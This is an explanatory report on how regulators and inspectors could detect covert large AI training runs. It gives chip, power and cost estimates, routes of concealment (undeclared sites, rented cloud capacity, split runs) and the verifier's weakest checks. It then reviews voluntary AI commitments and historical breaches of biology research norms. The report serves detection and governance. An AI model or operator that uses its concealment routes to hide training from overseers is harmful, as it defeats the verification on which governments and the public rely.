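# Detecting and governing covert large-scale AI training runs

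## What a covert training run is and what it needs

A covert training run is a large AI training run whose operator hides it to evade a law, agreement or professional norm that forbids it or requires the operator to declare it. The study of such runs borrows much of its method from arms control, where inspectors have long had to check commitments that states did not want examined. Several jurisdictions now require developers to report training runs above a certain size, and research groups have drafted international agreements that would cap or halt the development of the most capable systems. These rules restrain people who accept them or expect to be caught. The chance of being caught depends first on how many chips a run needs, how long it needs them, and how much electricity they draw.

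### Terms

The AI models discussed here are long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Computers run data through the model (for a language model, small fragments of text called tokens), measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both run on the same machines, so a verifier who finds a hall of AI chips does not yet know what they are being used for.

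Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the largest runs take more than 10^26 of them. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Only specialized processors can do this much arithmetic in a reasonable time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies such AI chips by features like dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices and very fast memory. Analysts usually use Nvidia's H100 as the standard, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" by computing performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a cluster as AI computing equipment under the control of a single entity. A data center is the facility that houses one or more clusters.

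Lawmakers and treaty drafters use these measures to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a threshold can also refer to processing speed. A limit on speed covers a cluster from the day its owner switches it on, whereas a limit on total FLOP applies only after the cluster has run long enough to exceed it.

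Baker and colleagues set the threshold for "large-scale" training, for their analysis, at thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Much AI research needs far less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Hidden research is therefore much harder to detect than a hidden large-scale training run.

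### Who might hide a run, and how

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, good security and perhaps secret data centers; an established AI company, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding; and rogue academics and researchers with few resources, possibly acting from ideology. He expects the third group to make slow progress, if any. He does not list criminal groups. They would face the same hardware costs as everyone else, and at the prices worked out below, they seem more likely to misuse someone else's machines than to build a site.

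Who has to detect a covert run also depends on who is hiding it. A company hides from a regulator that can, given grounds, obtain a warrant and seize its records. A state hides from foreign governments that have no such powers on its soil, and it can instruct its own companies to keep quiet. When inspectors find a hidden run at a private firm, they have to decide whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help, since a host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before foreigners do, and its failure to report one would count against it. A company may also hide a run only from the public, for example after a voluntary pledge to pause. That breaks no law, and outsiders have no right to inspect.

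An operator can conceal a training run in several ways, which call for different kinds of evidence. It may build an undeclared site. It may use a declared site for an undeclared purpose, reporting that the machines serve customers while some of them train a model. Or it may keep unreported chips at a declared site. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats undeclared data centers and unreported chips inside declared ones as separate problems, because a verifier who has listed every data center may still have miscounted the chips in them.

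An operator can also rent computing capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and so avoid checks that rely on tracing shipments or locating hardware. Renting is common in the industry, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing behind AI, notes that some leading developers mainly use cloud capacity owned by other companies. Epoch AI's list of large sites names Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle data center and the AI developer Anthropic as the user, and it gives three separate users for another site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a search that covered only the best-known developers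 would miss most of the chips on which a run could take place.

An operator may also split one run across many small, networked sites, a technique known as distributed training, which has its own technical drawbacks.

### The verifier's task

Baker and colleagues took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear programs, and adapted it to AI. Organizations that own or use large clusters first declare to the verifier what they hold and what they have done with it, preferably through technology that protects their trade secrets. The verifier must then establish that the declared uses are accurate and comply with the rules, that the declared machines have had no other large use, and that there are no undeclared machines, either in known data centers or at separate sites. If all three hold, no large violation can have occurred. The framework handles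 a complication about small violations separately.

Most forms of concealment correspond to one of these checks. An undeclared site fails the last check, and so does a scattered group of small sites under one controller, because Baker and colleagues count the chips together wherever they are. Secret training at a declared site fails the middle check. Rented machines are harder to classify because their status depends on the cloud company. If the company takes part in the regime, the hidden run is an undeclared use of declared machines; if it operates in a country outside the agreement, the machines themselves are undeclared.

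Dividing the task also shows which part is weakest. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten. A violator who knows these odds will build the hidden site, so the regime as a whole catches only three violators in ten, however good its other checks are. Baker and colleagues concede that this is a simplification. The route that is easiest to hide may also be the most expensive, and a violator might combine a little unreported use at declared sites with a small undeclared cluster, each too small to count as large by itself. To guard against such combinations, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

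A training run needs electricity, data and algorithms as well as chips. Baker and colleagues argue that counting these other inputs would be more intrusive and less certain than counting chips, because electricity has many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up almost no space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy, and that few companies make or own them in large numbers.

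### How many chips, how much power

For a language model, a standard approximation puts training compute at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes about four more. Epoch AI used parameter count and training data size to estimate that Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. Dividing that estimate by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

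The number of chips a training run needs depends on the total operations, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40 percent of the theoretical speed is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate, one H100 completes about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A 10^26 FLOP run of that length therefore needs about 29,000 H100s.

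*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Nvidia's data sheet to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. That includes the rest of the server but not the building's cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate a whole facility's peak draw. The table gives both figures and the price of the hardware at $35,000 per chip.

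| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Computing equipment | Whole facility | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | about 5 MW | $0.1 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 45–53 MW | $1 billion |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 190 MW | 225–265 MW | $5 billion |

These assumptions are consistent with figures for Colossus, the xAI system that led the world in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, and Pilz and colleagues estimate its performance at 2.0×10^20 FLOP/s, its power at 300 MW and its hardware cost at $7 billion, or 10^15 FLOP/s, 1.5 kW and $35,000 per chip. The utilization figure is less certain. The 10^26 FLOP run would need about 39,000 chips at 30 percent utilization and about 23,000 at 50 percent.

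The number of chips and the power a run needs also depend on its duration and the hardware generation. Spread over a full year, the same 10^26 operations need only about 7,900 H100s and some 10 MW, so a verifier must assume a duration to convert a FLOP threshold into a building size. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that pace, hardware three years newer would do the work of the 38 MW cluster on about 16 MW, so any table of this kind will increasingly overstate the power a violator needs.

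A run of 10^25 FLOP would use half the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is also the hardest of the three to see, because its site would need only 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. The 50 MW site for a 10^26 FLOP run should be visible from above, but it would not stand out among other data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and the number must have grown since. Only the 5×10^26 FLOP run would be conspicuous for its size. Its site would exceed roughly 100 MW, the size above which Epoch AI, an outside group, tries to catalog facilities using satellite images, permits and news reports, although it does not claim complete coverage even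 there.

The assessment above assumes that the covert run has its own site. It changes if the run is inside a declared data center, because the largest data centers now have more capacity than even the biggest run in the table needs. In November 2026 Epoch AI put New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene at 824 MW. The 5×10^26 run would use less than a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity. The 10^26 run's 29,000 chips would have filled 29 percent of the largest site in September 2024, which held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but under 4 percent of the largest site in May 2026, which held the equivalent of 760,000.

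The upper figure in the table matches the largest publicly known run, which Epoch AI identifies as xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Some developers publish too little for a direct estimate, so larger runs have probably taken place since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5×10^27 FLOP, which would need about 720,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly all of New Carlisle. Hiding a frontier run is therefore a different undertaking from hiding one of 10^26 FLOP. Runs of the smaller size are also becoming common. xAI's Grok-3 was the first known model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

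### What each requirement leaves behind

AI chips can be traced through their manufacture, sale and shipment, and very few places make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. The 29,000 chips in the middle example are few by comparison, and equal about 0.2 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers worldwide had received by late 2025.

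Supplying the power leaves evidence in the form of a grid connection or a private generator, and a steady load. At the household rate Pilz and colleagues use for Colossus, 38 MW is the consumption of about 31,000 homes. A utility will certainly notice a load that size but may attribute it to a factory. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, so the building needs cooling equipment, the feature that best distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the coolers visible in satellite images, and estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Construction also leaves permits and a sequence of images, but over a short period, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In September 2026 Epoch AI's catalog covered 86 sites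 and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest was presumably in lawful facilities that had not yet been listed.

The people who work on a covert training run can also reveal it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier development. The field is small enough that if a project recruited several dozen of them, others who know them could notice their absence. Smaller sites employ fewer people who could leak. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years, which would make projects harder to detect because running more copies of an AI system is less noticeable than recruiting researchers.

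Spending on a covert run leaves records in loans, invoices and payrolls. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle, $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, imply a cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. At that rate, the cost of the 10^26 site rises to nearly $1.5 billion. A state can hide that in a defense budget, but a listed company would have to hide it from its auditors. For a criminal group, even the $100 million of hardware for a 10^25 run is a large expense, and the equipment is hard to move or resell quietly.

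An operator who rents computing capacity leaves hardly any of these marks, because the building, power contract and chips belong to others and were already in place. The operator still leaves a customer account, a series of payments and the provider's record of how many machines ran for how long. The provider holds these records but may have no duty to examine them.

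## How far voluntary norms can restrain those who reject them

A cloud company with no legal duty to vet its customers may still refuse one because its staff object or because it fears for its reputation. Voluntary norms depend on this kind of pressure, which works on people who want something that others can withhold. The operator of a covert training run may want nothing from the people who could apply that pressure, and they can't punish a run they don't know about.

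### Pressure without legal force

Hiring is one way the pressure spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that the signal may mislead, because a candidate who wants the job has reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. Either way, the pressure works only on employers that compete openly for scarce researchers. A secret project with private money can pay more, and a state can assign people to the work. Both still need specialists, though, some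 of whom may share the norm.

Investors are a limited check on developers who reject voluntary norms. A company that needs outside money has to satisfy its investors, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors may prefer speed to restraint. A billionaire who pays for the chips himself and a ministry with a secret budget have no investors to satisfy, and both could afford the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $1 billion.

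Journals and conferences can refuse to publish work that breaks a norm. That matters to academics, although some still go ahead, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies against the consensus of his field. It matters much less to AI companies, which have largely stopped publishing how they train their models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on scaling in 2022. They want companies to restore that openness. Publishing these details was itself a voluntary norm, and companies largely abandoned it as secrecy became more valuable.

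Suppliers have more power over a self-funded operator, who must still get tens of thousands of chips from someone. But a boycott fails if even one reseller or cloud company is willing to deal, and a state may be able to order its own companies to sell. A state might hold back if it believes its rivals are holding back too. Staff and suppliers are therefore the main constraints on a self-funded private actor, while the main constraint on a state-backed project is how other states will respond.

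### The unilateralist's curse

A single capable actor who rejects a norm may be enough to defeat it, even if almost all the others accept it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several agents who all want the common good, any one of whom can take a step that significantly affects the rest. If each acts on a personal judgment of whether the step would serve the common good, the step goes ahead more often than it should, because every judgment contains some error and the agent most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

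The arithmetic is simple. If each of n able actors independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that none does is (1−p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1−p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent for ten actors and 64 percent for twenty. To keep that chance to 5 percent for twenty actors, each would have to be no more than about 0.26 percent likely to go ahead. The same calculation applies to selfish actors, who can break a rule without any error of judgment.

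It assumes that the actors decide independently, but real developers read the same research, buy from the same suppliers and watch one another. The table below keeps the average probability at 5 percent per actor and varies the rest.

| How the actors decide | Chance that someone goes ahead, ten actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 5% each | 40% | 64% |
| All alike | 5% | 5% |
| One time in ten, conditions give every actor a 50% chance of going ahead; otherwise nobody does | 10% | 10% |
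| Only one actor at most ever goes ahead | 50% | 100% |
| Independently, but one actor is far more willing and the rest are at 1% each | 46% | 84% |

The risk that some developer will violate a voluntary norm is much lower when developers share the same judgment. A winner-take-all contest raises that risk, because each developer who holds back leaves the prize open for another. Developers may also copy the first violator, which does not change the chance of a first violation but gives the verifier more runs to find.

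The last row is the most relevant to actors who reject the norm. If nineteen of the twenty actors each have a 1 percent chance of breaking it and the average is 5 percent, the remaining actor's chance is 81 percent. Persuasion works best on actors who were already unlikely to break the norm, and completely winning over all nineteen would reduce the chance that anyone breaks it only from 84 percent to 81.

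*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proposes that agents who could each act alone should defer to the group more than their own judgment suggests. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse need not affect every agent, because those who allow for their own fallibility, and for what others' restraint implies, will act alone less often. That is a fair correction, but it helps only with people who give weight to the judgment of others, which somebody who rejects the norm has already declined to do.

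A more basic objection is that acting alone is often right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection bears on whether a given limit on training is wise, but it doesn't change the fact that the more actors are able to break the limit, the more likely it is that at least one will. The same effect can help the verifier, because an employee who reports a hidden run also acts alone, and the more employees know about the run, the more likely it is that one will report it.

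### Deterrence and assurance

A person who rejects a norm may still comply if breaking it costs too much. In the simplest model, a violator goes ahead when

gain from violation > probability of detection × penalty.

If the verifier catches three hidden sites in ten, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter violators. This assumes that they keep the gain even when caught, which is plausible once they have a finished model and can copy its weights. If the verifier still catches three in ten but always early enough to stop the run, violators who are caught gain nothing, and the penalty needed to deter them falls to just over 2.3 times the gain.

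The penalty for violating a voluntary norm is lost reputation, recruits and business. That penalty is close to zero for an operator who cares about none of these, however likely detection is. Better satellites and chip records would expose the run but not deter it, unless somebody had the power to stop it or impose some other penalty. Violators also weigh the penalty against what they believe they will gain. A founder who expects his model to cure diseases, or a general who expects it to decide a war, may accept a penalty that would ruin an ordinary company.

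Assurance that a rival is holding back can help only if each side prefers mutual restraint to training alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of two rivals, training while the other holds back is worth 4, a race is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. In this case, a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by training whether or not the other does, and only a penalty can change that. But if mutual restraint is worth 4 and training alone is worth 3, each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. With these numbers, it needs to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back, and monitoring can supply that confidence without any punishment.

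An essay in War on the Rocks applies this distinction to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size. The essay argues that such an agreement is plausible if both countries expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the gains from concealment. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading side has no reason to take part. In the essay's words, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Even a shared interest may not be enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required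 intrusive inspection.

Assurance is even harder to get when many parties are involved. If any one of twenty rivals could spoil an arrangement, each would have to be about 98 percent likely to comply for a developer to be two-thirds confident that all of them would.

### AI commitments since 2023

AI developers have made or received a series of public appeals and pledges, none of them backed by a specific legal penalty.

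| Commitment | Who is bound | What outsiders can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nobody; it appealed to all AI labs | Nothing | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at signing | Safety policies that each company writes and publishes | Criticism |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, until February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own reports | Criticism; Anthropic could also amend the pledge |
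| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nobody; it appealed to governments | Nothing | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever the company opens to evaluators | An unfavorable published report |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Findings of auditors that each company selects | Political displeasure |
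| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic | Very little | Criticism, and possible liability for misleading investors |

The pause letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Some of those it addressed rejected its reasoning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Bostrom and his co-authors describe this situation, in which people who may all mean well judge the same step differently.

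The Seoul commitments went further on paper. The signatories, who included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But each company set its own limits, and only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing the risks.

Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is an assurance problem, since Anthropic was unwilling to hold back alone. The company still had a record stock market listing nine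 months later, though investors had many other reasons to buy.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked governments to pace frontier development, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei called the evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. He explained that Anthropic's own reports ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators too.

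Anthropic has largely followed through. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all its information on computing and training because some of it is commercially sensitive. METR's staff may therefore be the only outsiders able to notice an unannounced run. WPXI's story also reports that METR used its access to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure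 is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not show a breach of the September promise, because most of that year came before the promise was made.

OpenAI has delivered less. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's assessment of misaligned behavior covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Access limited to one selected run may reveal a great deal about that run, but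 it gives METR little chance of discovering another.

The White House accord of September 29 spread the idea of outside evaluation to four more companies. President Trump and six technology executives agreed on four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. None of the four layers limits the size of a training run or requires a company to declare one. A signatory could train a model in secret and still keep to the accord, provided it applied the same controls to that model. The accord has no Chinese signatory, and private chip buyers are not party to it.

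On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. METR's embedded staff might be able to confirm both, which is a good reason to have them there. The blog notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and this makes it more likely that the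 delay was real. A self-funded operator who makes no promises to investors does not face that risk.

### The case for norms

Norms are useful even where they fail to restrain the most determined actor, partly because they define what counts as a violation. Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the period absurdly short, but an employee can tell whether 14 days have passed. The commitment also exempts safety research, and this exemption is much easier to stretch because Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

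A clear norm can also make insiders more willing to speak. Suppose fifty people know about a hidden run and each is 1 percent likely to report it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. If a shared conviction that the run is wrong raises each person's likelihood to 5 percent, the chance becomes 92 percent. The independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for developers, since a project can select its staff for loyalty and frighten all of them at once. In October, for example, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote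 that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is accurate, a public commitment to evaluators had not by itself made staff feel safe talking to them, and legal protection for whistleblowers would matter more than the norm.

Norms also make laws easier to pass. Companies that already admit evaluators have less reason to oppose a rule requiring their competitors to do so, and legislators can see how a measure works before they impose it. Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would extend Anthropic's own practices to every frontier developer, lengthen the waiting period from 14 days to between 60 and 90, and give an authority the power to block training. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the White House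 accord also allows for its measures to become law, but the accord sets no date for this. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that the president announced on October 4 was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by the beginning of February 2027.

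## Scientists who acted against professional consensus

Biologists have worked under voluntary limits on their research since 1974, and several have broken those limits or acted before they were set. Their cases show how a breach is discovered when no inspector is looking for it. The best-documented case is that of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who announced in November 2018 that the first gene-edited babies had been born.

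### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Edits to an embryo's DNA, unlike edits to a patient's blood or liver, can pass to the person's descendants. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the step was appropriate. In 2017 the U.S. National Academies accepted that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases under strict oversight, which a researcher who wanted to proceed could read as the beginning of permission. Chinese rules had prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but set no specific criminal penalty.

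In June 2017, He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He fertilized the women's eggs in the laboratory and used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, to disable a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and another had a third edited child in 2019. The medical case was weak because clinics could already wash the virus from a father's sperm, as his own team did.

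Several checks could have stopped He Jiankui, but he got past all of them. He took unpaid leave in February 2018, and his university later said it had known nothing of the project. A court found that he and two collaborators had forged ethical review documents and misled the doctors who implanted the embryos, and that he had recruited people to impersonate the parents at medical examinations. Each of these checks relied on documents or people that he supplied.

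He also had his own sources of money. A Shenzhen program for attracting talent had given him 1 million yuan, which he used to start companies. One of them, Direct Genomics, received 40 million yuan in city subsidies and hundreds of millions from private investors. The experiment probably cost far less than these sums. Chinese investigators reported in January 2019 that he had raised funds himself to evade government and university rules. Documents journalists uncovered a month later suggested that the state may have paid for part of the work, perhaps without knowing what it was paying for.

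At least four American scientists knew something about He Jiankui's gene-editing project. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, heard of the plan in 2016. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, heard of it in February 2018 and says he urged He Jiankui to stop. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company Direct Genomics, to say that a woman was pregnant. The Associated Press (AP), which obtained the emails, reported that Mello disapproved and asked not to hear any more, but remained an adviser for another eight months. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University, told the AP that he was in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later said he had done no human research. Stanford reviewed its own staff's conduct and cleared them.

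None of the four is known to have alerted a regulator or gone public. Quake said he believed the project had ethical approval. Scientists usually keep one another's unpublished work confidential, and there was no obvious authority to contact about an experiment in another country. These reasons applied to all four, so their decisions to stay silent were hardly independent. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a confidential channel for reporting such research.

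The experiment came to light through China's clinical trials registry, where an entry describing it appeared early in November 2018, after the twins were born. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published the story on November 25, about 17 months after recruitment began. Medical journals generally refuse to publish unregistered trials, so a researcher who wanted scientific credit had a reason to file the entry. He Jiankui had also hired a public relations firm and recorded videos. He planned to reveal the births at a second international summit, which opened in Hong Kong on November 27, so Regalado's story brought the disclosure forward by a few days at most.

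The authorities punished He Jiankui quickly once they knew about his experiment. They suspended his research on November 29, 2018, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practicing medicine without a license. His collaborators, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received shorter sentences and lifetime bans from reproductive medicine. But a woman was already pregnant with the third gene-edited child when the story broke. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022, announced a new laboratory in Beijing that November, and became director of a genetic medicine institute at a private college in Wuhan the following year.

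China made the norm much stronger in 2020, when the National People's Congress wrote the prohibition into civil and criminal law, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases. The norm held at least once outside China. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to implant edited embryos. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and there has been no sign that he went ahead. But Rebrikov had asked first, so his case is little evidence of what a ministry could do about someone who didn't ask.

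### Earlier breaches, and experiments that outran the rules

The first modern research moratorium had a better record. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). They worried that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. No breach of the moratorium is known. It lasted only seven months, few laboratories had mastered the methods, and its proponents were among the scientists best able to do the experiments.

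In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main U.S. funder of biomedical research, made the precautions a condition of its grants. The first well-known breach came early in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to copy the rat gene for insulin, a result with obvious commercial value. The team put the gene into bacteria using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said that they destroyed the material when they realized this and repeated the work with a certified carrier. They published the result in June without mentioning the episode, although people in the laboratory knew about it. The journal *Science* reported it in September, about half a year after it happened, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. NIH began to relax its requirements within about a year because the feared hazards had not appeared.

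Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, went further in July 1980. The norm required a university committee to approve any experiment on patients beforehand, and his committee had not approved this one. He traveled to Jerusalem and Naples and tried to treat two women with a severe inherited anemia by inserting genes into their bone marrow cells. He used recombinant DNA, which the hospital in Jerusalem had not approved. His team and some of the doctors abroad knew about the treatments, which the *Los Angeles Times* exposed in October. The treatments did not help the patients and caused no known injury. Cline gave up his post as head of his division and lost part of his NIH funding. These penalties worked because he needed a university and public grants. NIH then set up a special review for gene therapy, and the first approved trial began in 1990, so this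 norm did become stronger.

Some experiments broke no rule but led the field to make one. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by NIH, separately produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Fouchier announced his result himself at a conference in Malta that September. In December a U.S. advisory board asked journals to leave out the methods. The following month 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, declared a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. They appear to have kept to it. Most groups that could do such work had signed, and they depended on governments that were then writing new rules. The board meanwhile reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012.

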